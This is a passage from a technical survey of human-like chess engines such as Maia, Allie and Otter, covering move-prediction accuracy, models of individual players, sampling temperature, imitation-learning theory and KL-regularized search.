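| Allie | Sequence of moves, both ratings, time limit | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Squares, seven earlier positions, both ratings | 79 million | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI never designed to play chess, scored 53.7% on the same positions, ahead of both older Maias.

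The two lowest scores, those of Maia and Maia-2, may be too low. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia the preceding moves, but Monroe and colleagues list it as a model without history. If it received only the current position in this test, its score could be up to three points too low. Maia-2 was trained on rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and Lichess rates the two separately. According to Tang and colleagues, a player rated 1800 in rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, so Maia-2 would treat a blitz player as weaker than they are. The comparison between Allie and Maia-3 is fairer, since both were trained on blitz games and both receive the preceding moves.

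Monroe and colleagues also measured the effect of position history separately. A small Maia-3 model with 5 million parameters predicted human moves with 54.0% accuracy from the current position alone and 55.4% when it was also given the seven previous positions. Extending the history to 31 previous positions didn't improve accuracy further. Most of the improvement was in games between weaker players.

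### The clock

People also choose moves differently when they are short of time. *Otter* presents a model that receives the last 20 moves, the time limit and the share of the player's time remaining. The model has only 15 million parameters and scored 55.23%, which would place it just below Allie in the table.

Otter's score isn't directly comparable with the others, however, because it comes from a different kind of test set. The positions come from rapid games played in February 2025, with equal numbers from 11 rating ranges, and they include the opening moves that the other tests leave out. The paper compares Otter's score with the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues reported for Maia-2, but that figure comes from yet another test set. The two-point lead therefore doesn't establish that Otter predicts human moves better than Maia-2, and it is even weaker evidence about how Otter compares with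 Allie or Maia-3.

Including the openings probably lowered Otter's score, since it matched 52.09% of moves in the first ten half-moves, below its average. Researchers exclude openings because players memorise them, but different players memorise different openings. An opening move is therefore easy to predict when the player's habits are known, but harder when the player is a stranger.

On the same positions, Otter scored 47.61% when given only the board and ratings, 52.85% when also given recent moves, and 55.23% when also given the clock and time limit. The clock helped by at least two percentage points at every rating level.

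The gain of over five points from recent moves is harder to accept. Monroe and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points from move history, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found three. In the first ten half-moves, the full Otter beat the board-only version by 12.6 points, although at that stage the board nearly always reveals which moves the players have made and both clocks are almost full. The extra inputs can hardly have added that much information. More likely, the board-only version was weak for other reasons, which would exaggerate the benefit of everything added to it.

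### The same design trained for strength

To make Leela stronger, Monroe and colleagues trained a Chessformer network to predict the moves that Leela's search had favoured in games against itself. They put this network into Leela and played it against a version with an older type of network of about the same size. In three matches of 2,000 games, with different amounts of thinking time, the new version was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points.

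Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. Their conclusion applies to the network design but not to any one trained network, because a network learns weak players' mistakes if it is trained on their moves, but not if it is trained on Leela's games.

### How high accuracy can go

A score of 57% may look poor for a model that has learned from millions of games, but people of the same strength disagree about what to play. If players choose move a in position s with probability p(a|s), the best possible predictor names the most popular move and is right with probability

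max_a p(a|s).

The highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average of this quantity over its positions. The quantity is about 30% for players rated 400 and about 84% for players rated 2500 when they face the early queen attack described above. No one can calculate the average directly, because most positions occur only once.

Models appear to be near the limit of how accurately they can predict weaker players' moves. Monroe and colleagues observe that accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for low and intermediate ratings, even as models improve. They think play at these levels is simple to model but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires understanding more chess. Using larger models improved accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones, and for very strong players Maia-3 beat earlier models without search by up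 to five percentage points.

Making the model larger may not improve it much further. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size raised its score by 0.3 points, while halving its training data lowered it by one point. They had already used a year of Lichess blitz games and doubted that anyone could easily collect ten times as many.

The limit on prediction accuracy also depends on the information the model is given. If half the players at some level prefer one move and half prefer another, a prediction based only on level will be right half the time at best, while one that also uses the player's own preference could be right every time. Earlier moves in the game and the clock give a little information about that preference, and the player's past games give much more.

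### Models of individual players

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes personal versions of Maia for 400 Lichess players. Each started as the network for players rated 1900 and was trained further on one person's games. Starting from a different one of the nine networks made little difference, even for much weaker players. The personal models were 4 to 5 points more accurate than the nearest ordinary Maia. This is almost as large as the gain from Maia to Maia-3 in the table, although the test sets differ.

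Improving accuracy took many games per player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games and from 53.2% to 55.0% for players with 5,000. For players with 1,000 games it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the network memorised those few games.

The researchers also used the personal models to identify players. Given 100 games by an unknown member of the group, they ran all 400 models on the games and picked the one that correctly predicted the most moves. They named the right player 98% of the time. With ten games they were right 86% of the time, or 47% if they ignored the first ten half-moves.

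An advantage of a few percentage points in predicting each move is enough to pick one person out of 400 because it adds up over many moves. Suppose 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and the right model predicts 55% of them while the wrong models predict 50%. The right model then gets about 1,650 moves correct and a wrong one about 1,500. If moves were independent, chance would typically shift each total by only about 27.

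Mistakes identified players at least as well as good moves did. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, they named the right player 98.9% of the time. Players seem to make their own kinds of mistakes, whereas a good move is often good for everyone. A coach could use this to find mistakes that a student tends to make but others at the same level avoid.

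Training one model per person is impractical for large groups. The same group of researchers developed a faster way to identify players, adapted from systems that recognise speakers by their voices. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that lists are more alike for games by the same person than for games by different people. Averaging the lists over 100 games gives a profile of the player. The program identifies someone by finding the known profile closest to theirs, and it needs no further training to handle a new player.

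Among 2,844 players, this method identified the right one 98% of the time. Much of that accuracy comes from openings, since a crude method that recorded only each player's first five moves got 93%. But when the researchers removed the first 15 moves of every game, their method still identified the right player 86% of the time, while the crude method, using the next five moves, got 24%. Skill differences can't explain the result either, because the method also worked among players who were all rated near 1900.

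The method's success rate at identifying players from their games fell to 54% among 41,184 players and was 31% among top-ranked players, who were much stronger than anyone in the training data. A player's profile also depends on their openings. When the researchers split one person's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets looked as different as games by two separate people. Changing openings could therefore help someone keep a second account anonymous.

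More recent work aims to predict a particular player's moves from fewer games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduced Maia4All, which extends Maia-2 by learning a list of numbers for each player rather than for each rating range. It first learns these lists for a set of "prototype" players. For a new player, a second network finds similar prototypes and uses them to estimate the player's list, which further training then adjusts. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), this further training can work with as few as 20 games, where earlier personal models needed thousands. A model that copies one identifiable person also raises ethical problems, which a later section discusses.

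### What the top move leaves out

Move-matching accuracy considers only the move a model ranks first, so it can miss large errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose that 60% of players at some level save an attacked piece and 40% play a particular blunder. One model gives these moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. Both models rank the saving move first, so both score 60%. But if they choose moves according to their probabilities, the first model blunders in 40% of games that reach this position, as often as the players do, and the second in only 5%.

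Accuracy can favour the less human program. Suppose 60% of players in a position save a piece and the other 40% all play the same alternative move. A program that picks between the two moves at random in those proportions will match a randomly chosen player 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A program that always saves the piece will match 60% of the time, although no group of people plays like that. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* similarly objects that accuracy ignores the natural variability of human decisions.

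Perplexity deals with part of this problem. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the person played, and lower is better. In the example, the first model has a perplexity of 1.96 and the second 3.42. On real games, Tang and colleagues report 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best Maia network, so Maia-2 typically gave the played move a probability of about 25%, and Maia about 21%. The difference is clearer than the one in accuracy.

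But perplexity is an average over all moves, so a model can have a good average while predicting serious mistakes poorly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found some evidence of this in the original Maia. They trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the ratings and the clock. The specialised networks did far better than Maia's move predictions on the same task, so Maia had apparently not learned some of the signs that a player was about to blunder.

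*Otter* reports that its model also underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to training, because blunders are too rare to have much effect on the total loss. This explanation is incomplete, because the loss is lowest when the model gives every move its true probability. A well-trained model should therefore give a 5% probability to a blunder that 5% of players make, although that blunder will almost never be its first choice.

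## Why an imitator can be weaker or stronger than the people it copies

How well an imitator plays depends partly on whether it picks moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities or always plays the likeliest one.

### How averaging removes mistakes

Suppose that 55% of the players at some level find the only sound move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among nine different blunders, 5% each. A perfect imitator gives the ten moves exactly these probabilities. Before picking a move, the program can adjust them with a setting called the sampling temperature, τ. It raises each probability p(a) to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

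q(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At temperature one, the imitator blunders 45% of the time, as the players do. At temperature 0.5, the program squares each move's probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. The sound move's 0.55 becomes 0.3025 and each blunder's 0.05 becomes 0.0025, so after rescaling the sound move has a probability of about 93%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of playing the most likely move, which here is the sound one, approaches 100%. The program can do this without any chess knowledge that the players lacked, because more of them chose the sound move than any one blunder.

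The vote can also favor a blunder. Suppose 60% of players make the same tempting blunder and 40% find the sound move. The imitator blunders 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and every time if it always plays the most likely move.

Over a whole game, the effect depends on how often each situation arises. Always playing the likeliest move avoids an average of 0.45 blunders per position where players' mistakes are scattered, and adds 0.4 per position where most players make the same mistake. With these numbers, the imitator plays better than the people it copies if scattered mistakes come up at least about as often as shared ones.

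Players share some mistakes. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) shows a position in which White can push a pawn to b6, which attacks the queen but throws away most of a big advantage. The Maia networks for ratings from 1100 to 1400 predict this push, while those for 1500 and above predict the correct capture. An engine that always played the 1100 network's first choice would make the mistake every time it reached this position. When players in the test games made terrible blunders, Maia's first choice was the same blunder about 25% of the time, so averaging could have removed at most about three quarters of these blunders.

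### How strong the Maia engines are

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues noticed the effect of averaging when they put their Maia engines on Lichess. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares a game against Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

Lichess rates the engines on their results, with a separate rating for each speed of game, from bullet (a minute or two per player) to classical. The table compares some of these ratings with the midpoint of the copied players' rating range, which is 1150 for Maia 1100 and 1950 for Maia 1900. One figure comes from chessbenchllm, a benchmark that tests language models against opponents of known strength, including both engines.

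| Engine | Speed | Rating | Compared with its sources | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Bullet | 1588 | +438 | 1 June 2024 | Lichess |
| Maia 1100 | Blitz | 1459 | +309 | 6 June 2024 | Lichess |
| Maia 1100 | Rapid | 1510 | +360 | 9 May 2024 | Lichess |
| Maia 1100 | Classical | 1605 | +455 | 20 May 2024 | Lichess |
| Maia 1900 | Blitz | 1644 | −306 | 11 June 2024 | Lichess |
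| Maia 1900 | Blitz | 1686 | −264 | 23 April 2026 | Lichess |
| Maia 1900 | Rapid | 1782 | −168 | 1 June 2024 | Lichess |
| Maia 1900 | Classical | 1816 | −134 | Fixed, undated | chessbenchllm |

Maia 1100 is much stronger than the players it copies, while Maia 1900 is weaker than the players it copies. These ratings for Maia 1900 contradict Anderson and colleagues' claim that every Maia plays above its training range. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had already concluded from Lichess ratings that Maia 1900 is clearly weaker than those players at every speed except bullet.

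The comparison is rough because the networks learned from games at several speeds, and no single rating scale exactly fits the games they learned from. The scales may also have drifted since, and people may play differently against an opponent they know is a bot. But these problems should shift both engines' ratings in much the same direction, so they can't easily explain why the ratings are so close. A player rated 1950 should score about 99% against one rated 1150. The engines' blitz ratings from June 2024 are only 185 points apart, which implies that Maia 1900 would score about 74% against Maia 1100.

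The number in an engine's name can therefore differ from its rating. *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed for language models, gives Maia 1100 a rating of about 1600 on human chess sites, which it describes as roughly the average for human players.

### Models that outplay everyone in their training data

Averaging can do more than lift an engine above the typical player it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when an imitator can beat the best of its sources. Suppose that k players supply the training data, and that each is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. A perfect imitator learns the average of their policies:

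f̄(a|s) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(a|s)

At temperature one, this imitator's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the best player's. Under these assumptions, the imitator can outperform the best player only at a low temperature, and only if the most likely move earns more, on average over positions, than the best player does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that an imitator can outperform a single player who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. It can also outperform a group whose members each play perfectly in some positions and randomly in the others. The group's random choices spread evenly over all the moves, so the one player who knows the best move makes it the most common choice.

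The test of the theory used three chess models trained on Lichess games from 2023. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and the other two had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models received the games as text, without a board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings came from games against the Maia bots on Lichess.

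At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere lists the 1000 model at about 1450. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players it copied. Estimating ratings through a chain of engines adds some error, but that error can't explain why the same model played better when only its temperature changed.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The researchers compared the weakest model's moves at temperature 0.001 and temperature one in positions from 100 of its games. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose games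 through a few large blunders that differ from player to player.

*Transcendence* attributes the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. For positions that occurred often enough, the researchers measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves. The spread was widest in the games limited to 1000 and narrowest in those limited to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same relation doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

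This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three sets of games that differ in skill as well as diversity. The diversity measure also covers mostly openings and endgames. It counts disagreement between two good moves as diversity, even though averaging over those moves doesn't improve play. The two successful models ended at about the same level, and the third did not exceed it. The same pattern would appear if models of this size, playing without a board or any search, couldn't get much beyond 1500.

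In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly by inventing a world of fictional facts and simulating experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about it. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

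People often share misconceptions, and voting doesn't correct them. Abreu and colleagues point out that an imitator can still outperform all its sources if people contribute more data on subjects they know well. In chess, for example, the players who know an opening best may also play it most often. A model trained on their games would then play each opening roughly as the players who use it most do, and could handle more openings well than any one of them. This can happen even at temperature one, because the mix of players supplying the data varies by position.

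Abreu and colleagues describe another way a model can surpass the experts it copies, by combining facts when no single expert knows them all. Playing the most likely move doesn't do this, and *Transcendence* stresses that its results show only the removal of errors, not new reasoning beyond a human expert's ability.

### Skill that an imitator has but doesn't use

A model of weak play can contain more chess knowledge than its moves show. Maia-2 is a single network that learned from players of many levels and takes the players' ratings as input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating and the best move at a high one. They wanted to test whether the low setting stops the network from tracking what is happening on the board.

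Simple classifiers trained on the internal state of a network that imitates human chess players could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. They were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player rating the network was set to imitate. The network therefore still represents the threat a beginner overlooks when it predicts the beginner's blunder.

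Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which converts the internal state into moves and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained it to give the best move at every rating setting. On new positions of the same kind, the network then gave the best move 82.8% of the time at settings below 1200, up from 14.4%.

Some of this gain may come from the choice of positions, because in all of them the move predicted for weak players is a blunder. The new layer could have learned partly to avoid the moves weak players tend to make. The versions trained for one concept also lost much of their advantage on positions about another. Still, a layer this simple could not have found the best moves unless the internal state already contained most of the information needed.

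The experiment can't show that Maia-2 has hidden skill beyond its highest setting, because it includes only positions that Maia-2 already solves at that setting. At settings from 1800 to 1999, retraining raised the share of best moves only from 89.4% to 91.2%.

### Planning that the records leave out

Averaging should help an imitator of strong players too, so something else must limit Maia 1900. Jacob and colleagues suspect that it is the lack of planning. A strong player may spend a minute working through variations before choosing a move, but the game record contains only the move. The network must choose the move in one pass, with the same amount of computation for every position.

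Suppose a certain knight sacrifice wins in 30% of the positions where it looks promising and loses in the rest, depending on a detail several moves ahead. Strong players calculate the variation and always choose correctly. A network that can't detect this detail learns to give the sacrifice a probability of 30% every time. If it samples at temperature one, it chooses correctly in 58% of these positions (0.3² + 0.7²). If it always plays the most likely move, it never sacrifices and is right in 70%. Lowering the temperature therefore raises its accuracy towards 70%, still well below the players' 100%.

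Several observations fit this explanation. The exception Jacob and colleagues found for Maia 1900 was bullet chess, where people have little time to plan. They also report that Go programs that only imitate had reached no more than a middling expert level on game servers, despite learning from much stronger players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that the Allie chess model, set to a rating of 2500 and always playing its most likely move, still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

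Puzzles isolate the problem better because they usually depend on seeing a short forced sequence. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess blog post, tested three Maia networks on 20,552 puzzles without any search. Judged by the first move of each solution, the networks trained on players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435, so learning from players 800 points stronger raised puzzle performance by only 24 points.

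However, a single pass through a network can be enough computation for strong chess. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained to reproduce a strong engine's evaluations reached grandmaster level without search. An evaluation measures how good a position is, while a human game record shows only which move one person picked. Maia may therefore be weak partly because it can learn little from each record, and not only because it doesn't search.

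### Small errors that build up

An imitator can also perform worse than the people it copies when it reaches situations that its training data doesn't cover. The usual example is a program that learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to return from the edge. If the car drifts slightly, the view no longer matches the recordings, so the program steers worse and the car drifts further.

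Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a cost between zero and one, and that the imitator departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. The total cost J of the imitator π̂ then satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π* is the expert. There are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps, which gives the square.

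In the worst case, an imitator never recovers from its first mistake. If it has a 1% chance of making that mistake at each step, it spends on average about 7 of 40 steps in trouble, or about 25 of 80. If it always recovered immediately, it would make on average 0.4 mistakes in 40 steps and 0.8 in 80.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first imitates the expert in the ordinary way. It then acts for itself, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to its data, trains again and repeats the process, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. With DAgger, the program's shortfall relative to the expert grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

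DAgger helps most where mistakes are easy to undo. A driver can steer back to the middle of the road, but a chess player who has lost a queen will usually lose the game even if an expert takes over, so u is large. The method also needs an expert who can be consulted during training, so a database of finished games isn't enough. To use it for Maia 1100, researchers would have to ask players rated 1100 what they would do in positions Maia had reached. It would be easier to ask a strong engine, but then Maia would stop learning how people play.

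Later theory found that plain imitation is often less fragile than the square suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained to minimise the average of −log p, the same loss that most of the chess models use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they showed that the shortfall in total reward is at most about

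R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of recorded games, R is the largest total reward possible in one game, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the penalty grows only in proportion to length. If the only reward is one point for winning, R is one and length disappears from the formula. When the expert's choices vary, as those of a crowd of players do, the guarantee is weaker and improves only with the square root of the number of games.

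Chess fits this theory quite well because each game has one result and a chess network uses the same parameters for every move. But the theory also assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. If strong players' moves depend on calculations that the network can't reproduce, no available policy matches them, and the guarantee no longer applies. The missing planning then causes errors and also removes the assurance that more data would eliminate them.

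It is unclear how much an imitator's errors build up in chess. Most positions occur only once, so imitators constantly have to generalise. Records of weak players also contain many blunders and the moves people played afterwards. Strong players seldom lose a piece for nothing, and often resign when they do, so a program that copies them has fewer examples of play after such a mistake. This shortage might contribute to Maia 1900's weakness, but nobody appears to have separated its effect from that of the lack of planning.

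### Strength and human mistakes need different temperatures

If an imitator accurately predicts the moves of a group of players who mostly make different mistakes, it is strongest at a temperature near zero, where it almost always plays the move it rates most likely. At temperature one, it makes mistakes as often as the players do. Allie, sampled at temperature one, performed at a rating of 1134 against players rated about 1100, while Maia 1100's ratings are hundreds of points above those of the players it was trained to imitate.

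Copying a weaker group of players can give an agent the right strength, but it doesn't make the agent's mistakes as varied as a human's. Maia 1100, which copies players rated about 1100, has about the right blitz rating to give a player rated 1450 an even game. But it always plays the move it predicts is most popular among the players it copies, so it makes only common mistakes. Someone who practises against it will rarely see the odd, individual blunders that real opponents make at either level.

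Sampling at temperature one also has a flaw, because each move is like that of a new player drawn at random from the group. A real player who misunderstands a type of position will probably keep making mistakes in it, while the program may play it well on one move and badly on the next.

For strong players, temperature one may not even give the right rate of mistakes. In the knight sacrifice example, the players never make a mistake, but the imitator does 42% of the time at temperature one and 30% of the time at temperature zero. These errors come from what the network can't detect, so no human made them. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report that without search, Allie blundered pieces in ways that strong players do not. Lowering the temperature makes such an imitator both stronger and more human, but it can't remove the errors that are the network's first choice.

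## Gaining strength while staying close to human play

An agent that imitates strong players is weak partly because it doesn't calculate, and lowering its temperature doesn't change that. Adding search would let it calculate, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a small search made Maia worse at predicting people's moves. Later researchers avoided this by letting the agent search while penalising it for departing from what people would probably play.

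### The objective

Suppose an agent has an estimate Q(a) of how good each move a is, from a search or from a network that predicts results. It also has an anchor policy τ(a), learned by imitation, which gives the probability that a person would play the move. The agent then uses the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ), where KL(π‖τ) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's move. The KL divergence is zero when the agent plays exactly as the anchor does, and it grows as the agent puts more probability on moves that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. With a very large λ the agent imitates people, and with λ at zero it always plays the move with the highest estimated value.

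At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't bring any gain. A little extra probability must therefore be worth the same on every move. Differentiating the objective gives this worth as Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. Setting it equal to one constant for all moves and solving for π gives

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ).

In other words, the agent takes the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value, and rescales.

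For example, suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and B is worth 0.1 more than A on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The human odds of B against A are one to four, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.1/λ). At λ = 1, the factor is 1.1 and B's share rises to 22%. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 and the share is 40%. At λ = 0.02, the factor is 148 and the share is 97%.

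Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would instead have cut B's share from 20% to 6%, because B is less popular. The KL objective shifts probability towards better moves rather than more popular ones, so it can also suppress mistakes that most people make. If 60% of players make the same blunder and its value is 0.3 lower than that of the other moves, an agent with λ = 0.1 makes it 7% of the time.

Whether this makes the agent more or less human depends on why the anchor gave probability to the worse move. If people really play A 80% of the time, an agent that plays B 97% of the time is stronger but less human. But the anchor can also mispredict people. In the knight sacrifice example described earlier, strong players always judge the sacrifice correctly, while their imitator plays it 30% of the time whether or not it works. Suppose the sacrifice gains 0.5 when it works and loses 0.5 when it doesn't,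 and a search can determine which. With λ = 0.1, the agent sacrifices 98% of the time when it works and less than 1% of the time when it doesn't, which makes it both stronger and closer to the players it copies.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the agent's divergence from its anchor can't exceed roughly D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. With a larger divergence, the penalty would outweigh anything the agent could gain over plain imitation. The bound is loose. In the example with A and B, it allows a divergence of 1 at λ = 0.1, but the actual divergence is 0.11.

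The penalty makes an agent human-like only if the anchor comes from human play. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses such a penalty to strengthen a chess network that plays without search, but its anchor comes from a strong engine's search, so the penalty keeps the network close to engine play.

### Tree search as a penalty

AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a position through many short trips into the tree, known as playouts. At each position along the way, the program follows the move with the largest value of

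Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

n(a) is the number of playouts that have tried move a from this position, N is the total over all moves, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks for each move as the program tries that move. When a playout reaches a new position, a network estimates the result from there, and the program averages the estimate into Q for every move on the path. After the last playout, the program chooses its move according to how often it tried each one.

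Programmers designed this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the shares of playouts approximately maximise expected value minus λ KL(τ‖π). This is the same kind of penalty with the two policies swapped inside the divergence. Its strength is

λ = c √N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of legal moves. A larger c therefore holds the program closer to the anchor. More playouts loosen the hold, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

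With the policies swapped, the solution is π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example with A and B, this gives B a probability of 22% at λ = 1, 45% at 0.1 and 85% at 0.02. The two versions hardly differ when the penalty is strong, but the swapped version leaves more probability on inferior moves that people like when the penalty is weak. Jacob and colleagues used both versions and did not find the choice critical.

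In AlphaZero, τ comes from a network trained on self-play, so the search stays close to the moves the program already tends to play. If τ comes instead from a network trained to imitate human players, such as Maia, the same algorithm keeps the search close to human play.

### Better prediction and better play in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tried this with three of the original Maia networks and 50 playouts per move. For Go, they trained an imitator on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. They varied c and measured how often the search's top move matched the person's move. They also ran 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it.

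| Setting | Maia 1100 accuracy | Maia 1500 accuracy | Maia 1900 accuracy | Maia 1900 score against itself without search | Go accuracy | Go score against itself without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
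| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Each Maia network predicted players at its own level. For players rated 1900, loosening the search's anchor to the imitator by lowering c improves both strength and prediction until c reaches 2. At c = 1, the program is stronger still but slightly less accurate than at c = 2. It remains more accurate than the plain imitator and scores 92% against it. At c = 0.5, the search outweighs the anchor, and accuracy falls below the imitator's.

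These results are consistent with the earlier finding that search harms prediction. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used a standard engine's settings, which suit strong play and give the human anchor too little weight.

Search improves predictions much less for players rated 1100. The best setting adds 0.2 points, and at c = 2 the search already makes predictions worse. This may be because the network's errors at this level are mostly ones that weak players make themselves, so search has few other errors to correct before it starts correcting the players' mistakes.

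If search supplies some of the planning that the records leave out, it should help more in slower games, where people have more time to plan. For players rated 1900, search raised accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 seconds added per move. For players rated 1500, the gain rose from 0.2 points to 0.7. This trend fits the explanation, though the figures for slow games come from few games.

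At c = 2, search also lowered the perplexity of Maia 1900 from 4.22 to 4.13, so it improved the probabilities of the moves that people chose less often, not just the top move.

The strength results need more caution. The opponent was the imitator sampling at temperature one, which made it a weak opponent because it blundered at random. However, the score at c = 1 was still 93% when both sides played at a temperature of 0.3. A score of 92% corresponds to a lead of about 430 Elo points, which could close or more than close the gap between Maia 1900 and the players it copies. Jacob and colleagues argue that a well-tuned version would match those players better, but they did not test it against people.

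### Searching for as long as a person would think

Zhang and colleagues tested search in games against people, using their chess model Allie. People think longer about some moves than others, so Allie's "adaptive" search sets the number of playouts in proportion to how long it predicts a person would think in that position. The average is 50 playouts.

More playouts would normally lower λ and so weaken the anchor to human play. The researchers therefore increased c in proportion to the square root of the number of playouts, which keeps λ roughly constant. This lets Allie evaluate its moves more accurately in critical positions without giving it more room to depart from what people play.

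Over several weeks, four versions of Allie and the Maia networks played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. Three of the Allie versions were set to their opponent's rating, so a perfect result would be an even score at every level. Zhang and colleagues grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured each program's calibration error in a band as the difference between its performance rating and its opponents' average rating.

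| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest of the nine networks | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, always playing its likeliest move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with 50 playouts for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
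| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie plays about 360 rating points below the strongest opponents, even when set to their rating. If it always plays the most likely move, the gap shrinks by only a third, and Allie becomes far too strong for weaker opponents. Adaptive search closes the gap, even though every part of Allie learned only from human games.

Some of the remaining error is probably noise. If the games had been spread evenly, each program would have played about 190 in each band, and chance alone would produce an average error of about 20 points. The advantage of adaptive search over no search is much too large to be noise. Its advantage over fixed search in mean error is less certain, but the 210-point difference against the strongest players is hard to attribute to chance.

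Both kinds of search predicted 55.9% of human moves, compared with 55.7% without search. So an agent can gain hundreds of points of strength with almost no change in move-matching accuracy, presumably because a few critical moves decide many games. An imitator of strong players can therefore have high accuracy without being as strong as they are.

Against players rated 1100, search made Allie's strength match its opponents' slightly less closely. With adaptive search, Allie performed at 1196, about the largest error for that version at any level. As with Maia 1100, looking ahead seems to correct mistakes that beginners make.

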